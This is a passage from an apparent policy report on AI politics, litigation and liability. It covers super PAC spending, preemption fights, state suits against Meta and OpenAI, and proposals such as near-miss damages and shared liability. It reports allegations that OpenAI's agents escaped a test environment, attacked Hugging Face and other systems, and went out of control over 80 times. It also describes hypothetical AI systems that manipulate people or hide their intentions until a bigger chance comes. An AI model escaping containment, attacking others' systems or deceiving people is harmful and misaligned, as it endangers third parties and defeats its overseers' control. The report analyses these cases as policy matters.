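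Greenpeace International also sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands. Drugmand reported in *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances* (2026) that the case was moving forward in June. In August, after a ruling by North Dakota's supreme court, Judge Gion ordered the group to drop any claim in the Dutch case that the American suit had no legal basis. He also barred it from seeking money to offset the verdict. A countersuit abroad therefore offers less protection than it first seemed to.

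A funder's legal risk depends on what its grantees do. An economist who testifies at a rate hearing runs little risk of being sued, while a group that organizes protests at a construction site runs much more. If one organization does both, a judgment over the protests can also use up its research money, so it makes sense to fund the two kinds of work through separate organizations.

### AI money in elections

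Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan's earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), describes spending meant to punish lawmakers who push for state rules.

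A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The company gave millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on the condition that none of the money went to elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. They fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, by Stan's figures. Sledge gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future's spending may not have kept a supporter of AI rules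 out of the seat.

The candidate it spent the most on in a competitive November race also lost. Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting her, a Republican running for Senate in South Carolina. Most Republicans whom either network backed lost too, though that may have more to do with a good year for Democrats than with AI. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, but its supporters could easily give more. At its July run rate, OpenAI alone takes in $100 million in less than a day.

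The money may have more effect by scaring candidates than by defeating them. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that heavy spending has led politicians to avoid AI altogether, and that an opponent can derail a political campaign for a fraction of what the campaign costs. The Bores race fits the second claim, since the side that spent about half as much got the result it wanted. But Lasher was the favorite from the start and might have won anyway.

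Foundations can't answer a super PAC directly, because American charities may not pay for election campaigns. Individual donors have to pay instead, and they get no tax deduction. Secrecy is a problem on the industry's side too. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

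### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and either side in a lawsuit can send one to outsiders. OpenAI sent subpoenas in 2025 while defending itself against a suit by Elon Musk, and at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company said they had received them. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics, which is a reasonable question in a case he brought. But some of the demands also covered the groups' other funders or their messages about California's SB 53, and their connection to Musk is much harder to see.

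Answering such a demand may force a small nonprofit to spend a large part of its budget on a lawyer. The founder of the Midas Project, a very small watchdog group, said that insurers then refused to cover the group. Donors also learn that a grant could expose their names and emails. States are now suing OpenAI too, so groups that help them could face similar demands.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

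Preempting state AI laws would free developers from new duties, much as a liability shield frees them from lawsuits. In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were again seeking support for preemption (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). Congress didn't pass it, and the administration turned to measures that didn't need a vote.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) follows those measures through late November. An executive order in December 2025 required the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection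 law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. It is probably right about the president, since an executive order can't cancel a state law on its own. But a threat can lead a state to change its law even without a court victory. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law in court, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any judge had ruled. The new version relies mainly on notices to the public, and EPIC complains that it drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had already delayed the original law before anyone sued, so the lawsuits don't fully explain the change.

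The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reports and transparency about risks. Laws that apply to everyone would stay in force, so people could probably still sue a developer for ordinary negligence.

On November 19 Trahan proposed a weaker form of preemption, called floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. If a federal law gave developers 30 days to report an incident, a state could still require a report within 15 days, but the federal law would override a state law that allowed 45. The usual kind of preemption would override both state laws.

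The change suggests that safety groups gained something by holding out. A draft from the same two lawmakers in June would have blocked state laws for three years, and one group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks politicians learn from such attacks to avoid the subject. He also points out that the draft would have turned the strongest state rules into federal law and funded the government's AI testing center.

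The better offer may never become law. Londono (2026) warns in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any strict bill would have to survive a presidential veto. Opponents of the 1997 tobacco deal also rejected an imperfect offer, then waited 11 more years for federal regulation.

### When developers ask for regulation

Unlike cigarette companies in the 1950s, some AI developers warn that their product might wipe out humanity, and they ask for rules. Kayser-Bril considers this self-serving. He argues that by talking about future catastrophe, developers drew lawmakers' attention away from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, and implied that only the companies could control what they had built. He notes that Musk and other executives called for a pause on new models in 2023 and that none of them paused.

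Regulation can also protect large companies from small ones. If audits cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.03 percent of its August revenue run rate on them, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend 20 percent. The same advantage may help explain why Philip Morris, unlike its rivals, supported federal regulation of tobacco.

The developers may instead believe their own warnings. Many of their employees took these jobs because they believed AI was important and dangerous, and some plan to give much of their new wealth to safety work. Anthropic has funded a campaign for rules that would bind Anthropic itself. The strictest parts of SB 53 apply only to large developers, so the law is a poor way to keep out start-ups. Kayser-Bril also says little about whether the warnings are true, and OpenAI's agents have since breached Hugging Face.

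Both readings can be right about the same company. A funder can look at which rules the company supports without settling its motive. A developer that asks for rules requiring transparency reports but opposes paying for the harm it causes is asking for the kind of regulation that costs it less.

### Preparing for the response

Grantees can pay for legal defense much more cheaply together than alone. If each of 50 groups has a 2 percent chance every year of facing a suit or subpoena that costs $1 million to fight, a group on its own would need to keep $1 million ready. Together, they can expect one such case a year, which would cost each group $20,000, and a shared reserve of $3 million would be enough in about 98 percent of years if the cases are unrelated. A company that subpoenaed seven groups at once would empty the reserve, so a funder should promise to top it up. A reserve of this size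 couldn't pay a judgment like the one against Greenpeace, but it could pay for good lawyers at the trial.

AI safety also depends heavily on one donor. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 funding in Manifund's figures, so an inquiry that made it pause its grants would hurt most of the field at once. A group with four donors of similar size can lose one and keep most of its staff.

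Sher Edling's experience supports early disclosure. The firm spent months withholding the names of donors whose tax returns already listed the payments, which made lawful grants look suspicious. A funder of litigation could publish the amount and purpose of each grant and a written promise not to direct the case or take a share of the recovery. Some donors will worry about harassment, but a subpoena or congressional inquiry may reveal their names anyway, at a worse time.

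Support from both parties takes longest to build, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and more than half the states sided with the oil companies in the Boulder case. Leicht recommends a range of organizations that each speak to a different political camp, including national security conservatives and pro-technology Democrats. If the whole field is aligned with one party, a single election can undo its work. The usual objection is that one large organization with a single strategy has more power, and public disagreement within the field does give legislators an excuse to do nothing. Leicht adds that people in Washington distrust newcomers with money, so these groups need time to hire experienced staff and earn a reputation before the next fight over a bill.

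## Lawsuits against AI developers and who pays for them

Between June and November 2026, 12 states sued OpenAI. Nine have Republican attorneys general and three have Democratic ones, a mix that climate lawsuits have never had. The states based much of their legal approach on recent cases against social media companies, which followed the tobacco suits of the 1990s.

### From tobacco to Instagram

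In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury blamed Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and Google's YouTube for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

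A day before that verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay far more. The state had sued under a consumer protection law that allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, accusing Meta of misleading the public about the risks to children. Jurors estimated that 75,000 people under 18 had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of those risks. They chose the maximum penalty for each, for a total of $375 million.

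Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he ruled that it had, because the harm to teenagers was also straining schools, hospitals and the police. He held Meta liable even though New Mexico's teenagers use other platforms more and have many other reasons to be unhappy. The state only had to show that Meta had contributed substantially to the harm. That is much easier than proving how much of the harm Meta caused, as climate researchers have tried to do for oil companies.

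Biedscheid ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund. About $420 million of it will pay for treatment for young people, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, likens the fund to money for an environmental cleanup, whereas the jury's $375 million penalty was for past conduct.

The judge was more cautious about Meta's products. He limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and banned most notifications to them at night and during school. But he did not restrict infinite scroll or autoplay, partly because Meta's competitors use them too and weren't part of the case. He also refused to order changes to the algorithms or appoint a monitor, because the state's proposed standards were too vague. The changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal, according to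 PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

### Meta's settlement with the states

Less than three weeks later, on August 26, Meta settled with most of the other states, soon after a federal trial began in California. The states had accused Meta of designing its apps to encourage excessive use, misleading the public and illegally collecting data from children under 13. The main agreement covers 47 states, and Texas reached its own for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The main agreement still needed a judge's approval when Meta announced it.

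Meta guaranteed $12 billion over ten years and will pay about $5 billion more if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar payments and restrictions, as OPB reported in *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). Teenagers will generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and these limits will tighten if the rivals join. Linking tighter limits to the rivals' participation addresses the concern that stopped Biedscheid from going further, which was that strict rules for Meta alone might only send teenagers to TikTok.

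The settlement also provides for an independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that the auditor's recommendations won't be binding, though Meta has to draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness. Parents probably won't see the auditor's reports, because the states have to keep them confidential.

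The states settled for much less than the New Mexico award would imply. New Mexico has about 0.6 percent of the American population, so awards of the same size per person nationwide would total roughly $150 billion. Even if Meta makes every payment, the settlements total about $18 billion, or 12 percent of that. But New Mexico could lose its award on appeal.

Meta's shareholders will probably pay nearly all of the settlement, since a fixed bill, like the ones New York planned for oil companies, gives Meta no reason to raise its advertising prices. The tax comparison in Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) fits the size of the payments but not their effect. Unlike a tax on teenagers' screen time, the payments give Meta no reason to reduce that time, so any benefit has to come from the changes the settlement requires and from how states spend the money.

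Private cases continued after the deal. In October, Meta settled with a teenager during another trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

### The suits against OpenAI

The table describes what the plaintiffs allege. OpenAI's lawyers will contest much of it.

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Main allegations | Who was harmed or endangered |
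|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June | OpenAI hid ChatGPT's risks and marketed it to children | Users, including children |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | October 14 | False claims of safety, harmful advice, misuse of children's data | Mainly users, but also people whose computers AI agents might attack |
| Texas | By November 20 | Harmful advice, a product addictive to children | Users, including children |
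| California | November 16 | Reckless testing of experimental models, misleading claims about safeguards | Anyone who relies on computers connected to the internet |
| Oregon | November | Weak age checks and parental controls | Young users and the victims of a school shooting |

Florida's suit also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and accuses the company of suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Texas is suing Altman too, under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

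The eight states that sued in October filed separate complaints with long identical passages. They mainly claim that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it knew otherwise (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, violence and delusions and given dangerous medical advice. As in the Meta cases, they also allege that the company made its product flattering and emotionally engaging to keep people using it.

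OpenAI replied that it has stronger protections for young people than many competitors, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate models.

Oregon is suing OpenAI for $2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026). The state alleges that poor age checks and parental controls contributed to a school shooting in British Columbia. At OpenAI's July run rate, $2 billion is about 18 days of revenue. The connection will be hard to prove, because Oregon has to show that better controls would have affected one person's decisions and then explain why a shooting in Canada entitles Oregon to the money.

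Private plaintiffs have filed dozens more suits. Tech Justice Law, a litigation and advocacy nonprofit, filed four in San Francisco on October 14 and had already filed a dozen with other lawyers. California courts have grouped many of these into one coordinated proceeding, which saves money because the families' lawyers don't each have to fight over the same documents. A proposed federal class action over children's data is proceeding separately.

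OpenAI will probably find it harder than Meta to defend itself with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. That defense failed for Meta in New Mexico because the state was challenging the design of its platforms. ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model, so the company can't easily argue that someone else wrote them.

### Claims about danger to the public

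Most of these allegations concern ChatGPT users who got hurt or hurt someone else. The breach of Hugging Face in July was different, because OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of a company that hadn't agreed to take part in any test.

On August 4 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of a group of states, complaining that the company had never confirmed that its closed test environment was closed. The states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show they were under control. Alabama later opened its own investigation and issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

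The October complaints all raise the danger of rogue agents, and Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. But consumer protection laws don't fit these claims well. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that some observers see a mismatch between these laws and accidents that happen inside a company and involve models nobody has bought.

California tried a different approach. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a suit against OpenAI on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). He accuses the company of breaking the state's unfair competition law and of creating a public nuisance, a claim that doesn't require anyone harmed to have been a customer.

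In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped. He says hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. He adds that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Bonta, other attacks hit a foreign government's health databases and OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI has refused to give investigators a full account.

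Bonta argues that the public shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments, an argument very close to the polluter-pays principle. If he wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, and perhaps to pay for repairs, as the New Mexico court ordered Meta to do.

The 80 incidents could make it much easier to win a court order against an AI developer. New Mexico's courts can act against a harm that hasn't happened yet, but only if it is highly probable. California's courts don't have to follow New Mexico's, but a judge anywhere would hesitate to restrict a company over a remote danger. If unsafe tests carried a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, no plaintiff could call the catastrophe highly probable. But after 80 losses of control, a plaintiff could easily argue that another one is likely, and an order to prevent small escapes might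 also prevent a large one.

The penalties may matter less. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, which is three minutes of its revenue. If the court counted a million misled customers, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The penalty would therefore depend mainly on how many people had heard OpenAI's assurances, and hardly at all on how dangerous its tests were.

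### Who pays the lawyers

So far, taxpayers are financing California's suit, since the complaint lists only lawyers from the attorney general's own office. Most states have fewer lawyers to spare, so they hire private firms.

Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, Steven Blankinship, recommended hiring Kibler Fowler & Cave on a contingency fee to investigate OpenAI and handle any lawsuit. The eight October plaintiffs share the same counsel, so the others may well have similar arrangements. In its case against Meta, New Mexico used Motley Rice, whose co-founder Ron Motley represented many of the states against the tobacco companies. Under New Mexico's nuisance law, a losing defendant also has to pay a reasonable fee for outside lawyers, so Meta may have to pay the state's.

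In the private cases, nonprofits work alongside commercial firms. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, the nonprofit Tech Justice Law and Edelson, a large plaintiffs' firm, represented them. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit best known for criticizing social media, has provided technical expertise in chatbot cases. Its backers have included the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organization of eBay's founder.

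In October 2025, ten foundations, including Omidyar, MacArthur, Ford and Packard, launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program to give the public more say over AI. The program has to cover education, jobs, culture and democracy as well as litigation, so litigation can get only a small part of the $100 million a year.

AI safety donors have mostly avoided funding lawsuits. One exception is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has made small grants to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that works on lawsuits about catastrophic risk and helps whistleblowers. Few other groups do this work, because law firms working on contingency can't earn a fee before a disaster happens.

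California is suing the OpenAI Foundation, which funds AI safety work, as well as the company it controls. Much of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so a very large judgment could shrink its future grants. The claims so far are too small to affect its grants much. Even Oregon's $2 billion claim is less than 0.2 percent of OpenAI's July valuation.

### What nobody else would pay for

The states would almost certainly have sued OpenAI without any grants, because a trillion-dollar defendant and the Meta settlement are enough to attract contingency lawyers. A donor who helped pay for Oregon's $2 billion claim might only save a law firm some money. Donors can make more difference by funding legal work that brings in little or no money.

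Contingency lawyers have a reason to prefer cash to safer testing. Suppose OpenAI offers to settle a state's lawsuit for either $100 million with no change in its testing, or $20 million with strict outside checks on every experimental model. A firm with a 20 percent fee would earn $20 million from the first and $4 million from the second. The attorney general makes the final decision, but will hear a lot of advice from that firm. A nonprofit with a donor's money could advise the state with no stake in the size of the payment. It could also sue only for a court order.

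Funding for expert witnesses is another gap. In its case against Meta, New Mexico called experts in addiction, child abuse and the design of social media. One used Meta's internal data to show that about 195,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the state were using Instagram each month in early 2024. A law firm working on contingency will pay for experts like these if it expects a large award. It is less likely to do so in a case about the security of a test environment, where the penalty might be $200,000 and an expert who works 300 hours at $600 an hour would cost $180,000.

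Good expert witnesses may also be hard to find. Many of the people who understand how to contain AI agents work for developers or hope to. Redwood Research helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face breach, which could make it awkward for Redwood's staff to testify against OpenAI. Donors could pay university researchers to prepare to testify, though OpenAI's lawyers would ask in court who had paid them.

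The money could also pay AI safety researchers to write and test specific rules for states to request in court. In the New Mexico ruling, Biedscheid agreed that Meta's algorithms contributed to the harm but refused to order changes to them, partly because the state had asked for something he couldn't measure. California could face the same objection if it asks a judge to make OpenAI's tests "safe". It would do better to ask for specific rules, such as no internet connection during certain tests, or a system that stops every agent within a minute of an escape. Developing such rules would cost perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars, and other states could reuse them.

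Outsiders to a lawsuit can also file friend-of-the-court briefs to inform the judge, which is cheaper still. Encode, a youth-led nonprofit, filed one in December 2024 in Musk's suit against OpenAI, supporting his request to stop the company from becoming a for-profit business. Such a brief might cost $50,000 and earns no fee. Its effect is usually impossible to measure, since judges receive many briefs and often cite none of them. The best time to pay for one is probably when a court is about to decide a new question that will affect many later cases, such as whether unsafe AI testing can be a public nuisance.

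### Is this AI's "Big Tobacco" moment?

Many people called Meta's settlement social media's "Big Tobacco" moment. An expert told the Harvard Gazette that the comparison works, at least as a description, because the settlement appears to be the largest the states have ever reached in a consumer protection case outside tobacco (Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026)). But Meta is paying far less relative to its profits. Its guaranteed payments average $1.2 billion a year, about 2 percent of its 2025 profit. The tobacco settlements required yearly payments larger than the industry's entire 1997 profit, although smokers ended up covering most of them.

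AI developers have paid much less for harm to users. The chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits for undisclosed sums. In the largest known settlement by an AI developer, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, a claim unrelated to safety. No state sued OpenAI until June 2026, and no state suit against the company has yet led to a reported payment.

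There is better evidence that suits have changed products. OpenAI announced parental controls within days of the Raine family's suit, and it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, when dozens of other cases were pending. Regulators, legislators and the press were also putting pressure on the company, so these changes can't be attributed to the suits alone, but the timing suggests that the suits sped them up.

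These changes have little to do with catastrophic risk. Neither a break reminder nor an age check would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The chatbot suits could even make a catastrophe slightly more likely if OpenAI moves some of its safety staff from containing agents to protecting teenagers. The suits may also lead legislators to think of AI safety mainly as a problem of children and chatbots, which is easier to explain to voters than a security flaw in a test environment.

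A second problem is that suits over false safety claims might lead lawyers to advise developers to say less about safety, since a developer that promised nothing would be harder to sue for deception. California is suing OpenAI partly over its public statements that it tested its models under strict control, which the state considers misleading. California's SB 53 limits how much large developers can withhold by requiring them to publish their safety plans, but they can still keep those plans vague.

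The best argument that chatbot suits also reduce catastrophic risk is that they may expose internal documents. The October complaints cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to give safety research more computing power, and accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing. If a judge allows discovery on those claims, the states could obtain records that are relevant well beyond chatbots. But a company can settle early to keep such records private. The states suing OpenAI could refuse to settle unless it releases the records, as Minnesota did with the tobacco companies, though the states' contingency lawyers would earn nothing extra from the release.

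## Charging AI developers for risk before a disaster

California is suing OpenAI over attacks that have already happened. After a far worse accident, there might be nobody able to pay for the damage, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers and economists have therefore proposed several ways to make AI developers pay for the risk of a disaster, most of which would charge them before one happens.

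### Why damages after the fact fall short

Suppose a developer has assets A, and in any year there is a probability p that one of its models causes a disaster with total harm H. The developer's expected loss from lawsuits is at most:

p × (the smaller of H and A)

If p is 1 in 100,000, H is $10 trillion and A is $400 billion, the expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $4 million a year. A precaution that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year but the developer's expected liability by only $2 million. A company that cared only about its legal costs wouldn't take the precaution.

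Canada's cigarette companies also could not have paid the damages they faced, but the provinces could collect from future cigarette sales, whereas an AI developer that had just caused a catastrophe might have no future sales.

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer with $400 billion could pay for all of the hurricane damage but only 2.5 percent of the pandemic's cost. OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation would do little to help it pay, since its shares would collapse after such a disaster. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, adds that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that even a smaller catastrophe might stop the courts from working.

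Victims might also lose in court. Under negligence law, they usually have to show that the company skipped a well-established precaution. Weil compares this to a car accident, where the court asks whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk. If a developer runs all the usual tests and a criminal still gets around the model's safeguards, the developer probably owes nothing. Weil wants courts to apply strict liability instead, so that developers would pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, as people who use dynamite or keep tigers do.

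Developers have other reasons to be careful. Their executives would suffer in a pandemic like everyone else, and losing $400 billion would end the company. But each developer fears that if it slows down to be safe, a less careful rival will overtake it.

Most of the proposed remedies have a precedent in tobacco or climate policy.

| Remedy | Nearest tobacco or climate precedent | When developers pay |
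|---|---|---|
| Near-miss damages | Punitive damages in smokers' lawsuits | After a small accident |
| Shared residual liability | New York's climate law, under which the remaining companies would cover a missing company's share | After a disaster that one developer can't pay for |
| Compulsory insurance | The escrow that states require from cigarette makers outside the 1998 settlement | Every year |
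| AI superfund | Vermont's climate superfund law | After the harm |
| Windfall Clause | Tobacco settlement payments, which also grow with the business | Only if profits become enormous |
| Corrective taxes | Cigarette taxes and carbon prices | Every year |
| Safety tax credits | Tax breaks for energy efficiency | Never, because taxpayers pay |
| Mandatory testing and approval | FDA review of new tobacco products | Before release |
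| User fees | The FDA's tobacco fees | Every year |

### Damages for near misses

Weil would charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe when their systems cause a smaller harm. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those patients, and Weil would add punitive damages for the much larger disaster that the same kind of misbehavior could have caused.

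If the conduct that creates the risk of a disaster also causes a payable accident with probability q, the right addition is:

added award = p × H ÷ q

With q at 1 in 100, the added award is $100 million ÷ 0.01, or $10 billion. The developer has a 1 percent chance of having to pay it, so its expected loss is $100 million a year, equal to the full expected harm. A company with $400 billion can pay a $10 billion award.

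Using punitive damages for small accidents to charge for the risk of disaster only works if small accidents are much more common than disasters. In the example they are 1,000 times as common, and Weil estimates that punitive damages could then cover harms up to 1,000 times as large as a company can pay for. If they were only ten times as common, the punitive award would have to be $1 trillion. The developer could pay at most $400 billion, so it would expect to lose about $40 million a year, which is ten times as much as without the award but well short of $100 million.

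OpenAI's 80 losses of control suggest that warnings are common for now. But if an incident harms no outsider, there may be nobody who can sue. Weil points out that a more capable system might also behave well until it got a chance at something much more ambitious, leaving no near miss to punish.

American courts are wary of awards like this. In *Bullock v. Philip Morris*, a judge cut 99.9 percent from an award that also covered people outside the case. The US Supreme Court ruled in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If an AI accident did $50 million of damage, a punitive award of nine times that would be $450 million. A 1 percent chance of paying it would add only $4.5 million to the developer's expected loss. Congress could pass a law allowing larger awards, but companies would probably challenge that too.

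A $10 billion penalty would also give developers a strong reason to hide accidents or quietly pay off the victims. They might learn to prevent small accidents without making a large one less likely. If a company halved q, the probability of a small accident, while courts kept the award at $10 billion, its expected bill would halve but the risk of a large accident would stay the same. Near-miss damages therefore depend on incident reporting and on courts updating their estimates.

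### Sharing the bill

Friedman proposes that when a disaster costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. The idea comes from state funds that pay the policyholders of failed insurance companies. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, estimated from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses a similar formula to charge banks.

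Suppose five developers have $400 billion each. If one caused a $1 trillion disaster, it would pay $400 billion and the other four would share the remaining $600 billion. A $10 trillion disaster would use up all five developers' money, and victims would recover 20 percent of their losses, compared with 4 percent if only the responsible developer paid.

With the same p as before, the industry would expect to lose $20 million a year from one company's risk. The company creating that risk would still expect to lose only $4 million of that, and its rivals would bear the other $16 million. The scheme therefore reduces risk only if the rivals can make the company behave better.

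Friedman expects that rival AI developers could cooperate on safety. They might share safety tools, agree on outside audits, or set up a joint insurer that charges safer members less, as many large American law firms have done. He suggests exempting this cooperation from antitrust law. It is plausible for a handful of companies that already watch each other closely. But OpenAI would have to let competitors examine its unreleased models, and companies could use the exemption to keep out newcomers. Rivals would also be less able to pay if investors sold all AI shares after a disaster.

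The obvious worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before other developers pay. He would consider exceptions, such as for a developer close to an important safety breakthrough, which might have to repay its rivals over time. He also notes that judgment-proof companies already push part of the cost onto the public, who can do much less about it than rival developers can.

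Compulsory insurance would help most with small developers. A legal requirement for $50 billion of cover would have little effect on a company with $400 billion, which could already lose eight times that much. At the same p, a start-up with $100 million in assets would expect to lose $1,000 a year without insurance, however large the disaster, but would pay an annual premium of at least $500,000 with it.

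An insurer can also refuse to cover a developer that tests badly. But insurers normally set prices using records of past accidents, and there are no past AI catastrophes. In October 2025, Friedman treated commercial insurance for such catastrophes as something that might become available. Weil thinks regulators and insurers will need much better methods for estimating how much harm a particular model could do.

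Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power in 1957 by capping operators' liability under the Price-Anderson Act. Weil argues that a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing accidents. He is right about incentives, since a cap legally shields a company from paying for any damage above it. But without a cap, private insurers might refuse to offer any cover.

### An AI superfund and the Windfall Clause

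In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) suggests that states copy Vermont's climate law and bill AI developers for public costs their models cause. If cyberattacks rose sharply over five years, for example, developers would pay part of what the state spent on recovery. Frazier would also bill large companies that replace workers with AI too quickly, to help pay for retraining and support.

Suppose a state spends $500 million recovering from cyberattacks, and investigators trace 20 percent of the damage to AI. Developers would together owe $100 million, and a developer responsible for 40 percent of the relevant AI use would pay $40 million. The 20 percent is very hard to establish. Frazier calls it a big assumption that anyone could trace a meaningful share of attacks to advances in AI. He thinks dividing the bill among developers might be easier, because a few companies make the most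 popular models. But market share is a poor measure of responsibility if criminals prefer one model because its safeguards are weak.

Frazier expected years of litigation over Vermont's law and advised other states to watch how it went. Since then, two federal judges have ruled against New York's version. They relied mainly on the Clean Air Act, which doesn't regulate AI, but a state AI superfund could also be challenged as preempted if Congress passes a national AI law.

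A superfund that bills developers only after the damage doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem. A state could instead collect the money early and spend it on protection, such as better security for hospitals and water systems. This spending would be like the climate laws' spending on drains and sewage plants, and would reduce the harm even if developers didn't change their behavior.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a voluntary contract for a future in which AI makes some companies extraordinarily rich. A company would promise to donate part of its profits if they reached a large enough share of world output. The paper gives these sample rates, each of which applies only to the profit within its band.

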